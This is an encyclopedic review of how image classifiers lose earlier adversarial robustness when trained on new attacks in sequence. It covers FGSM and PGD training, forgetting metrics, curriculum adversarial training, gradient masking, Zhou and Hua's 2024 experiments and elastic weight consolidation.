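# Forgetting of earlier adversarial robustness during sequential training on new attacks

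## Adversarial training, continual learning and how forgetting is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers create such examples against their own model and train it to label them correctly. New attacks keep appearing, and retraining from scratch against every known attack takes a lot of computation. It takes less to start with a model that already resists an old attack and train it further on the new one, but the model often loses part of its resistance to the old attack. Researchers working on curriculum adversarial training first reported this loss in 2018. It is a form of catastrophic forgetting, and most of the evidence about it comes from image classifiers.

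### Attacks and adversarial training

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described a fast way to make adversarial examples. A classifier in training has a loss, a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, pixel by pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would push the loss up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in that direction and shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε:

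$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the changes all push the output the same way, so their effects add up. On handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made against it. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network of the same kind on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples, and its error rate on FGSM examples was 17.9%. They regenerated the examples throughout training, using the current version of the model.

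The threat model defines what counts as a small change. It states which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. For images, the allowed changes are usually limited by a perturbation budget, also written ε, that caps the size of the change in some norm. An ℓ∞ budget lets each pixel value move by at most ε, so it allows faint noise everywhere. An ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. An ℓ1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, so it allows a large change to a few of them. A white-box attacker knows the whole defended system, a gray-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker has only the system's outputs or a substitute model to practise on.

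Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ in the allowed set S that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data D. The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly for a network of realistic size, so developers use an attack to approximate the solution. FGSM gives a crude approximation, and projected gradient descent (PGD) gives a better one. PGD takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it.

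Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it classified correctly under attack, was 46% against white-box PGD and 64% against black-box attacks, which are weaker. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had access to. Both figures also apply only to one ℓ∞ set S. The formula gives no guarantee for changes outside S, and a new attack often amounts to a new S.

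PGD can also make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to a step size fixed in advance and a loss whose gradient can vanish when the model is very confident. They proposed AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It combines two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

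Some attacks do not fit a pixel budget. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) proposed StAdv, which bends the picture slightly by moving pixels in a smooth field of small displacements instead of changing their colours. Shifting an image by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance although the picture looks the same, so an ℓ2 budget can rule out changes that nobody would notice. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv (ReColor), which applies one smooth, bounded function to the colour of every pixel, so that all the reds, for example, become a little lighter together. ReColor cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to 3.0%. Combining ReColor with other attacks cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier to 3.6%.

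### Learning one thing after another

Researchers observed catastrophic forgetting long before adversarial training existed. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the addition facts for one (1 + 1, 2 + 1 and so on) and then on the facts for two. After one round of training on the twos, the network no longer answered the ones correctly. In a companion experiment, a network easily learned two lists of word pairs when trained on both together, but forgot the first list when trained on them one after the other. A network stores what it has learned in weights that all its tasks share, and ordinary training on new material changes those weights without protecting what was learned earlier.

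Continual learning is the study of how to train in sequence without this loss. Its remedies fall into three broad families.

Replay mixes old material into the new training. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes it as perhaps the most widely used approach, and explains that a small sample of old data can be enough because learning something takes more data than retaining it. For a model that faces a series of attacks, replay means storing old adversarial examples or running the old attack again. The drawback is that the old material must be kept, and *SPARS* (2026) points out that strict limits on memory or privacy can rule replay out.

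Regularization needs no old data. It adds a penalty to the loss for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which researchers tried in 2024 on FGSM followed by PGD, is one such penalty. A related method penalizes changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights. *Neural Networks Remember More* (2025) mentions that a weight penalty may also make new tasks harder to learn.

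The remaining family of methods gives each task its own parameters, which later training cannot change, so forgetting is almost ruled out by design. But these methods often require the task's identity at test time. This is a problem when the tasks are attacks, because adversarial images don't come labelled with the attack that produced them.

Most continual learning research has a model learn new classes, and the model can lose robustness as it does so, even if the attack never changes. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identified this problem, in which a model that resists attacks on pictures of dogs may stop doing so once it trains on later classes. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured it on CIFAR-10 split into five pairs of classes, using PGD under one fixed budget. Adversarial training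 on all ten classes at once gave a robust accuracy of 50.93%. Training on the pairs in turn gave 15.65%, and replaying 200 stored images raised that only to 17.86%. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced double gradient projection, which stores no old images. It restricts weight updates to directions that barely change the network's outputs on earlier tasks or the sensitivity of those outputs to small changes in the input. Over sequences of ten tasks it preserved robustness better than the alternatives tested, even under AutoAttack, though with perturbations slightly smaller than is usual in the field. All three studies keep the attack fixed and change the images from task to task, usually by adding new classes, although two of Ru and colleagues' four tests only rotate images of the same ten digits or scramble their pixels. A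 remedy for this kind of forgetting need not work for the forgetting of earlier attacks, where only the threat model changes, or vice versa.

### The accuracy table

Researchers measure forgetting by testing the model on every task after each training stage and recording the results in a table. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) describes this table for ordinary tasks. When attacks replace tasks, entry (i, j) is the robust accuracy on attack j after training stage i. In the invented example below, a model trains on three attacks in turn.

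| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| After stage 2 | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| After stage 3 | 24% | 42% | 54% |

Each column shows robust accuracy on one attack over the course of training. Accuracy on attack 1 falls from 50% to 24%, so forgetting is 26 percentage points. On attack 2 it is 60 − 42 = 18 points. *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022) leaves the last task out of the average because the model has only just learned it. Attack 3 is therefore excluded, and average forgetting is (26 + 18) / 2 = 22 points. A negative value would mean that later training had improved resistance to an earlier attack.

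Papers measure forgetting from two different starting points. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) subtracts the current score from the best score the model ever had on the task, and Mi and colleagues do much the same. Backward transfer, which Ru and colleagues report, starts from the score just after the model learned the task and counts a loss as negative. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) gives both kinds of measure. The two agree in the table above, but they can differ. If robust accuracy on attack 1 had climbed from 50% to 56% during stage 2, which is possible when two attacks resemble each other, and had then dropped to 24%, forgetting would be 32 points from the best score and 26 points from the score just after learning attack 1.

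Average accuracy is the mean of a row. After stage 3 it is (24 + 42 + 54) / 3 = 40%. Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the average accuracies after each stage, each calculated over the attacks seen so far. Those averages are 50%, (30 + 60) / 2 = 45% and 40%, so average incremental accuracy is 45%.

Whether the model appears to improve or decline depends on which attacks are included in the average. Its average over the attacks seen so far falls as training proceeds, but its average over all three attacks rises at every stage, from 26.7% to 35% to 40%, with a mean of 33.9%.

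A model can show low forgetting and still be vulnerable to an attack, because it may never have learned to resist it. A model that reached 26% on attack 1 and ended at 24% would show only 2 points of forgetting but be no safer than the one in the table. In Mi and colleagues' results with 200 stored images, a replay method called DER++ showed less forgetting on adversarial data than plain replay (35.09 points against 69.58) but finished with lower robust accuracy (14.46% against 17.86%).

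None of these figures measures how well the model performs against an attacker who can choose among the attacks. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) measures this with the error rate against an adversary who picks the worst perturbation for each input. The corresponding accuracy, called union accuracy, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the set. An example with five invented test images shows how low union accuracy can be.

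| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 4 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The model scores at least 60% against each attack, but the attacks succeed on different images. Only image 5 is classified correctly under all of them. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest single-attack accuracy, and the two are equal only when the other attacks also fail on every image where the strongest attack fails. Calculating union accuracy therefore requires the results for each image, not just the table of stages and attacks.

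Even union accuracy measures robustness only to attacks used one at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that blend ℓ∞ noise with a small rotation and shift of the image, each at a reduced budget. On CIFAR-10, one model had 65.7% union accuracy on the two attacks but 56.0% accuracy against the blend.

### Overwritten knowledge and conflicting attacks

When accuracy falls down a column of the accuracy table, there are two possible causes. Training on the new attack may have overwritten something the network could have kept, in which case a better training method might prevent the loss. Or the attacks may conflict, meaning that the features that protect the model from one expose it to the other, so no model of that kind can resist both, whatever the order of training.

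Tramèr and Boneh proved that such conflicts exist in a simple setting. Their classifier must separate two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the correct label, and many weak features, which are mostly noise but correlate slightly with the label. The classifier can rely on the strong feature or on the sum of the weak ones. An attacker with a small ℓ∞ budget cannot flip the strong feature but can shift every weak feature enough to reverse its correlation with the label, so only a classifier that relies on the strong feature is robust to this attack. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can hardly change the sum of the weak ones, so here only a classifier that relies on the sum is robust.

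Mixing the strategies does not help. Tramèr and Boneh showed that any classifier for this task has an average error of at least one half over the two attacks, no better than always giving the same answer. They proved nearly the same result for ℓ∞ noise paired with small rotations and shifts. They acknowledge that their data are far simpler than photographs, so the proof shows that conflict is possible but not how much of it occurs with real images.

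Joint training, which means training on all the attacks together, can help show whether robustness is lost because of the training sequence or because the attacks conflict. Tramèr and Boneh tried two forms. One trains on the adversarial examples from every attack, and the other trains, for each image, only on the example that raises the loss most. Both use all the attacks throughout training, so the model has no earlier stage to forget. If joint training produces a model that resists all the attacks and sequential training does not, the sequence is the cause. If joint training also falls short, conflict is a possible cause.

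Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 model only against ℓ∞ attacks and another only against ℓ1 attacks. The first reached 71.0% accuracy on ℓ∞ attacks, and the second reached 66.2% on ℓ1 attacks. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, a single model could in principle match both results, with a union accuracy of 66.2%. The best jointly trained model reached 61.1%, which was 5.1 points below that ideal but far above the ℓ∞ model's union accuracy of 16.4%.

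Suppose someone trains a model on ℓ∞ attacks, then on ℓ1 attacks, and gets a union accuracy of 35% (an invented figure). The model is 31.2 points below the ideal, but joint training recovers 26.1 of those points, so most of the loss comes from training in sequence. Conflict could explain at most the remaining 5.1 points or so. If we compared the sequential model only with the separately trained specialists, we would attribute all 31.2 points to forgetting.

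Joint training is an imperfect benchmark because it shows what one method achieved, not the best any model could do. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Tramèr and Boneh's joint training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks gave only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. The network had learned a step-like response that leaves PGD with no gradient to follow, so it appeared to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks in training but failed against attacks that use no gradients. A poor joint score may therefore reflect poor training rather than a real conflict between robustness to different attacks. It may also reflect a network that is too small, since Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification takes considerably more capacity than ordinary classification.

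The score can err in the other direction when the test attacks are weak. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which trains a competing joint model, suggests that Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies might drop if the attacks were restarted from several random points. But Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 such restarts on CIFAR-10, so a lack of restarts probably didn't distort the 61.1% much.

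Joint training also requires computation that grows in proportion to the number of attack types, which is a large part of the appeal of training in sequence.

A conflict that limits one network need not limit a system of several. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at the edges, so a simple rule could send images with black edges to the model trained on rotations and all others to the ℓ∞ model. On average over the two attacks, the pair would do as well as the two models do separately. This works only if each image goes to the right model, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of attack, may be robust to neither.

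## Curriculum adversarial training, 2018: training on stronger attacks erased resistance to weaker ones

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) came across forgetting in *Curriculum Adversarial Training* while working on overfitting. They had trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with Mądry and colleagues' method. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at about 45% and then fell, while its robust accuracy on training images kept rising. Cai and colleagues attributed this overfitting to using a strong attack from the start, so they proposed starting with weak attacks and strengthening them as the network improved.

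### Lessons of rising strength

The curriculum has lessons numbered 0 to K. In lesson 0 the network trains on unaltered images. In each later lesson l it trains on examples made with l steps of PGD, written PGD(l), against its current weights. K was 7 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

After each pass through the training data, the algorithm measures the network's union accuracy on a separate validation set, over unaltered images and every attack from PGD(1) to PGD(l). When this accuracy hasn't improved for ten passes, the algorithm restores the weights from the best pass and starts the next lesson. The validation test covers the earlier attacks, but the basic version of the algorithm trains only on the current one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) objected in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that the method has no principled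 way to time the increases in attack strength, so developers must tune the schedule by hand.

Cai and colleagues' version of PGD divides the perturbation budget by the number of steps:

$$x^{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x^i + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^i, y)\right)\right)$$

Here k is the number of steps, and the clip function keeps pixel values in the valid range. The k steps of ε/k add up to at most ε, so no pixel changes by more than the budget. PGD(1) is FGSM. PGD(2) takes two steps of ε/2, so a pixel ends up either ε away from its original value or back at that value if the steps cancel out. With the SVHN budget of 12/255, PGD(6) moves pixels by 2/255 per step and PGD(9) by about 1.3/255. So PGD with fewer steps is a different attack as well as a weaker one, and training on PGD(9) doesn't automatically cover the examples that PGD(6) produces.

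More steps do not always make an attack stronger. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019), Wang, Ma and colleagues measured how close each adversarial example came to a local maximum of the loss. Examples made with the same number of steps varied widely on this measure, and extra steps could overshoot the maximum, so they considered the number of steps an unreliable measure of difficulty.

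### What the network forgot

The clearest case of forgetting came from a ResNet-50 that Cai and colleagues trained on SVHN with the basic curriculum. After lesson 7, its accuracy under PGD(6) and PGD(7) was almost 100%. After lesson 9, its accuracy was below 10% under PGD(6) and had also fallen sharply under PGD(7).

PGD(6) and PGD(9) have the same ℓ∞ budget, so a network that resisted every change within that budget would resist both. The conflict that Tramèr and Boneh proved between different kinds of perturbation therefore cannot explain the loss of resistance to the weaker attack.

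The score of almost 100% is suspicious because an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classified only 95.66% of *unaltered* SVHN test images correctly. If both figures come from test images, the attack seems to have made the task easier, possibly because PGD uses the correct label to compute its gradient. The noise it adds can therefore carry information about the label, and a network that trains on such noise for long enough may learn to infer the label from it. In that case, part of what lesson 9 erased was the ability to recognize one attack's noise, and the network had never been as robust as its score suggested.

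### Batch mixing

Cai and colleagues' remedy was batch mixing, an early form of replay. In lesson l, each training batch contains unaltered images and examples from every attack up to PGD(l). The loss is a weighted sum over the attacks:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l} \alpha_i \sum_{(x,y)} L(\theta, A_i(x), y), \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{l} \alpha_i = 1$$

A_i(x) is the image after i steps of PGD, and A_0(x) is the unaltered image. Cai and colleagues gave every attack the same weight, 1/(l + 1). In lesson 7, a batch of 200 images would contain 25 unaltered images and 25 examples from each of the seven attacks.

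The method regenerates the old attacks' examples against the current network, whereas SSEAT (2024) replays stored ones. Mixing also reduces the computation per batch. In lesson 7, the attacks take an average of 3.5 steps per image, compared with 7 if every example comes from PGD(7). But developers must know all the earlier attacks and be able to run them again. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) uses a related form of mixing, adding original training data to adversarial examples during retraining so that the model keeps its accuracy on unaltered inputs.

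Batch mixing made the networks more robust to the attacks in the curriculum. It raised the ResNet-50's union accuracy over those attacks from 67.48% to 73.36% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.72% to 79.02% on SVHN, where forgetting was far worse. A DenseNet-161, a deeper network, improved from 63.85% to 73.05% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.25% to 65.16% on SVHN. The low scores without mixing came mainly from the training sequence, since a single network could learn to handle all these attacks when they stayed in the training data.

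### Stronger attacks reverse the result

Cai and colleagues then tested the same kinds of model against a larger set of attacks, including PGD with up to 100 steps, an optimization attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and black-box attacks built on substitute models. The table gives the union accuracies for ResNet-50. Its last column shows the effect of a further defence, which rounds the input pixels at test time.

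| Data and training | Attacks in the curriculum | Larger set of attacks | Larger set, rounded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 45.78% | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| CIFAR-10, curriculum | 67.48% | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| CIFAR-10, curriculum and mixing | 73.36% | 2.85% | 65.93% |
| SVHN, standard adversarial training | 19.59% | 19.59% | 19.59% |
| SVHN, curriculum | 10.72% | 0.00% | 62.39% |
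| SVHN, curriculum and mixing | 79.02% | 0.43% | 75.66% |

On CIFAR-10, the model trained with batch mixing scored highest on the curriculum's attacks and lowest on the larger set. Mixing raised accuracy on the curriculum's attacks by about 6 points, but accuracy on the larger set fell from 41.09% to 2.85%. With standard adversarial training, accuracy was less than half a point lower on the larger set than on the curriculum's attacks. A developer who looked only at forgetting would have picked the mixed model, even though it had almost no defence against PGD run for longer.

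The SVHN baseline is little use for comparison. Its score of 19.59% equals the share of SVHN test images that show the digit 1, so the network had probably learned to answer 1 for every image. Cai and colleagues noticed that its training was making no progress.

"Curriculum Adversarial Training" described the collapse as a failure of "attack generalization", meaning that the network had overfitted to PGD with at most K steps. Training on more steps would not solve the problem, since an attacker could always use more steps than the developer had.

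### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which also spoiled Tramèr and Boneh's joint training on MNIST, offers a more specific explanation: adversarial examples exist within the budget, but the gradients do not lead an attack to them. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, showed how training against weak attacks can produce it. They measured how far the loss around an image departs from the straight line that its gradient predicts:

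$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{T}\nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

If γ is small, the gradient predicts the loss well across the whole neighbourhood. If γ is large, the loss surface is jagged, and an attack that takes only a few steps can miss adversarial examples. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. With 1 or 2 steps, γ was around 10, and accuracy under a strong attack of 200 steps and 20 random starts was 0%. With 4 or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. The networks trained on 1 or 2 steps had learned to defeat weak attacks without becoming robust.

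Researchers call a sudden collapse of this kind catastrophic overfitting, which is easily confused with catastrophic forgetting. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes it as a loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during training on attacks that require less computation. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) links it to gradient masking in networks trained on FGSM.

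The early lessons of the curriculum use these weak attacks, and batch mixing keeps them in every later batch. The network may have developed a jagged loss surface in lessons 1 and 2, and later training may have done little to smooth it. Weak attacks in the batch were not enough on their own to cause the collapse, because a CIFAR-10 network trained with mixing but no curriculum still scored 38.69% on the larger set. Cai and colleagues did not measure the shape of the loss, so their results do not show whether the mixed model masked its gradients. But one of their baselines shows a similar pattern. A DenseNet-161 trained on SVHN with PGD(10) reached 88% accuracy under that attack, 9% under PGD(50) and 5% under PGD(100).

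### Rounding the inputs

Cai and colleagues addressed the collapse with quantization, in which the model rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels (4 bits) before classifying an image. They reasoned that rounding leaves an attacker with a finite set of distinct images, so a stronger attack would often produce the same rounded image as a weaker one, and the network would already have trained on it. With rounding, the mixed CIFAR-10 model's score on the larger set rose from 2.85% to 65.93%. The DenseNet-161 reached 69.27%, the best CIFAR-10 result in the paper. With ResNet-50, clean accuracy was moderately lower, at 88.49% for the complete method against 94.31% for ordinary training.

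The argument about a finite set is weaker than it sounds. Sixteen levels are about 16/255 apart, and the CIFAR-10 budget lets an attacker move a pixel by 8/255 in either direction, so almost every pixel can still cross into a neighbouring level. With 3,072 colour values in each image, the number of possible rounded images is still enormous. Rounding can also magnify a change, since a tiny increase can move a pixel just below a boundary up a whole level, which is about twice the original budget.

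The SVHN results give another reason for doubt. Without mixing, the curriculum model had forgotten most of the attacks in its own curriculum and scored 10.72% on them. Rounding raised the score on the larger, harder set to 62.39%. Rounding happens only at test time, so it could not have restored anything that training had erased. It may have disrupted the noise that these particular attacks produced or stopped the attacks from working properly.

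Rounding is a well-known source of gradient masking. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains, for quantized networks, that a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An attacker can avoid the problem by making adversarial examples on a smooth version of the model and then using them on the rounded one. Cai and colleagues do not explain how their attacks obtained gradients through the rounding. If the attacks differentiated it, they would hardly have changed the image, and if they ignored it, they were not designed for the model they were attacking. The larger set included black-box attacks, which avoid this problem but are usually weaker.

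*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) checks for masking using five standard signs that Anish Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. Masking is likely if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, if attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images, if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, or if a larger budget does not help the attacker. The 2024 defence passed all five checks. For example, its accuracy was 76.31% under one step of PGD and 43.65% under 20 steps, and it fell to 0% with an unlimited budget.

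Cai and colleagues did not report separate white-box and black-box accuracy for their complete method, but they did for thermometer encoding, a competing defence that also quantizes its inputs. On SVHN, its accuracy was 94.77% against white-box attacks but only 48.67% against black-box ones, a clear sign of masking. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found the same sign in a defence that rounds values inside the network and concluded that simple quantization does not improve robustness. Neither result directly tests the 2018 method, but both make it hard to accept its score of 65.93% as a measure of robustness.

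### Later tests of the curriculum

In Cai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the curriculum without rounding had no advantage over standard adversarial training on the larger set of attacks. Later tests gave broadly similar results. In Wang and colleagues' 2019 comparison on a large CIFAR-10 network, the curriculum scored 46.06% under 20-step PGD, and standard adversarial training scored 45.8%. Under a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, the scores were 42.28% for the curriculum and 46.8% for standard adversarial training. The curriculum's clean accuracy was also almost 10 points lower. Zhang and colleagues reprinted these scores in 2020, so their table is not a further test.

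*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reran the curriculum and evaluated it with AutoAttack. The curriculum scored 34.61%, compared with 35.70% for standard adversarial training. Neither the 2019 nor the 2025 paper mentions rounding the inputs, so neither tested the complete 2018 method. That method's published scores predate AutoAttack and are best read as reflecting what researchers could measure at the time.

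### Who reported the effect first

The forgetting result has held up better than the defence, but Zhou and Hua (2024) overlooked it. In *Defense without Forgetting*, they state that they are the first to discuss and verify catastrophic forgetting of robustness under a sequence of attacks. They do not cite Cai and colleagues, who had named the effect, plotted it and proposed a remedy six years earlier.

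Zhou and Hua can still claim to have made this forgetting a research problem in its own right. In the 2018 work, training on a sequence of attacks was a technique, and the developer knew every attack in advance, chose the order and could rerun old attacks at any time. Zhou and Hua assumed that new attacks keep appearing after a model is in use, and that data from old ones may no longer be available. They formally defined this task, tested sequences in both hard-to-easy and easy-to-hard order, and varied the perturbation budget. They also compared existing continual learning methods on the task, including in experiments that trained on FGSM and PGD in turn.

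## FGSM and PGD in sequence, 2024: tests of parameter and feature penalties

Zhou and Hua used two attacks in their main experiments, FGSM as the easy one and PGD as the hard one, and treated unaltered images as a third task. They ran every pair of tasks in both orders, and all three in sequence, from unaltered images through FGSM to PGD and in reverse.

The MNIST experiments used a small network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, a perturbation budget of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and 40 PGD steps. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, used 34-layer Wide ResNets, a budget of 8/255, and ten PGD steps of 2/255. The baseline was plain adversarial training, with no protection for earlier tasks, and the reference was joint training on all tasks in the sequence.

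A CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD and then on FGSM ended with 17.14% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42.56% after joint training on the two attacks. Zhou and Hua's tables list only the scores after the last stage, so readers can only estimate how much the network forgot. Another of their networks, trained on unaltered images and then on PGD, reached 45.52% under PGD. If the first network was at about that level before FGSM training, it lost about 28 points. Joint training came within 3 points of that level, so the two attacks hardly conflict, and nearly all the loss comes from training in sequence.

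### Which order forgets more

The table gives the scores for plain adversarial training and joint training on the first attack of each sequence. The results on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of a large photograph collection, come from Zhou and Hua (2024), *Supplementary Material for “Defense without Forgetting”*.

| Data | PGD accuracy after PGD, then FGSM | PGD accuracy, joint training | FGSM accuracy after FGSM, then PGD | FGSM accuracy, joint training |
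|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.56% | 94.29% | 96.48% | 96.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.14% | 42.56% | 34.90% | 49.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.89% | 21.45% | 24.08% | 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.18% | 28.34% | 14.04% | 30.76% |

On three of the four datasets, the network lost more of its earlier robustness when it trained on the hard attack (PGD) before the easy one (FGSM) than in the reverse order. On MNIST, it lost almost all its resistance to PGD when FGSM came second, but almost none of its resistance to FGSM when PGD did. Zhou and Hua suggested that adapting to a simple attack is so easy that the model overfits and gets stuck in a poor solution. There is also a simpler reason to expect the asymmetry. Both attacks work within the same budget, but PGD searches it more thoroughly. A network trained on PGD last will therefore usually still resist FGSM, but training on FGSM last doesn't guarantee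 resistance to PGD.

Zhou and Hua's general statement that the hard-to-easy order causes more forgetting does not hold on CIFAR-100. Training in that order, on PGD and then FGSM, scored half a point lower than joint training, while training on FGSM and then PGD scored 11 points lower.

The CIFAR-10 figure of 34.90% is also doubtful. The same number appears in the paper's results as the FGSM accuracy after a different sequence, FGSM followed by unaltered images. It is also slightly lower than the same network's PGD accuracy of 35.21%, although PGD is the stronger attack. It may be a copying error. The order effect on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on this figure, because it also appears in the three-stage sequences. The network ended 10.65 points below joint training on FGSM when going from easy to hard, and 22.49 points below it on PGD when going from hard to easy.

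Another entry must be wrong. Joint training has no order, so its scores should be the same whichever way the sequence runs. But for joint training on FGSM and unaltered CIFAR-10 images, FGSM accuracy is listed as 47.65% in one direction and 57.65% in the other. Plain sequential training on unaltered images and then FGSM gave 49.30%, which is either slightly better than joint training or about 8 points worse, depending on which figure is correct.

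For some pairs of attacks, accuracy on the first attack ends far below joint training in either order. In the supplement, Zhou and Hua paired FGSM with an adversarial patch, which covers part of the image with a conspicuous pattern. FGSM accuracy ended 23 points below joint training when FGSM came first, and patch accuracy ended 41 points below when the patch came first. Training on the second attack did not protect against the first well enough to prevent these losses. In a five-stage sequence that began with PGD, the largest loss was on the patch, the third task. Patch accuracy ended 27 points below joint training, compared with 12 points for PGD. Zhou and Hua remark that CAD, a competing study from 2023, ignores both the order and the strength of attacks.

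### Two budgets for the same attack

Zhou and Hua also trained on PGD at two budgets. They list a budget of 8/255 for the strong attack and 80/255 for the weak one. This reverses ordinary usage, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does and more. They probably swapped the numbers by mistake. In the supplement they argue against the belief that training with a large budget protects a model from attacks with a smaller one, and that argument makes sense only if the strong attack has the larger budget.

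As labelled, the results show that training on the strong attack and then the weak one left 10.89% accuracy under the strong attack, compared with 36.57% for joint training. The opposite order left 36.59% under the weak attack, compared with 37.03%. The order effect appears again, but the scores don't fit a budget of 80/255 under either reading. That budget lets every colour value move by almost a third of its range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured 30.65% for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at only 16/255. An accuracy of about 37% at 80/255 is hard to believe unless the attack used much less than its full budget. Ten steps of 2/255, the setting in the other experiments, would move a pixel by at most 20/255 from its original value. The experiment suggests that changing the attack's settings can cause forgetting, but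 it gives little evidence about the effect of the budget itself.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Zhou and Hua added three standard continual learning methods to adversarial training as baselines for their own method, AIR. None of the three needs old adversarial examples.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They reasoned that a large network can perform a task equally well with many different weight settings, so a good solution to the new task probably exists close to the old solution. EWC looks for it in three steps.

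1. Train on the old task A and save the final weights θ*.
2. Estimate how much each weight matters to task A. The measure is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, written F_i. In practice, developers take the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives an example's label, square it, and average over a sample of examples. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples were enough for CIFAR-10.
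3. Train on the new task B with a penalty for moving weights that matter:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i (\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and a higher F_i makes the pull stronger. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, with what the network learned from task A serving as the starting belief about the weights for task B. Nobody can calculate that belief exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve around θ*, narrow for weights with a high F_i and wide for the others. The formula has a squared term because the logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic.

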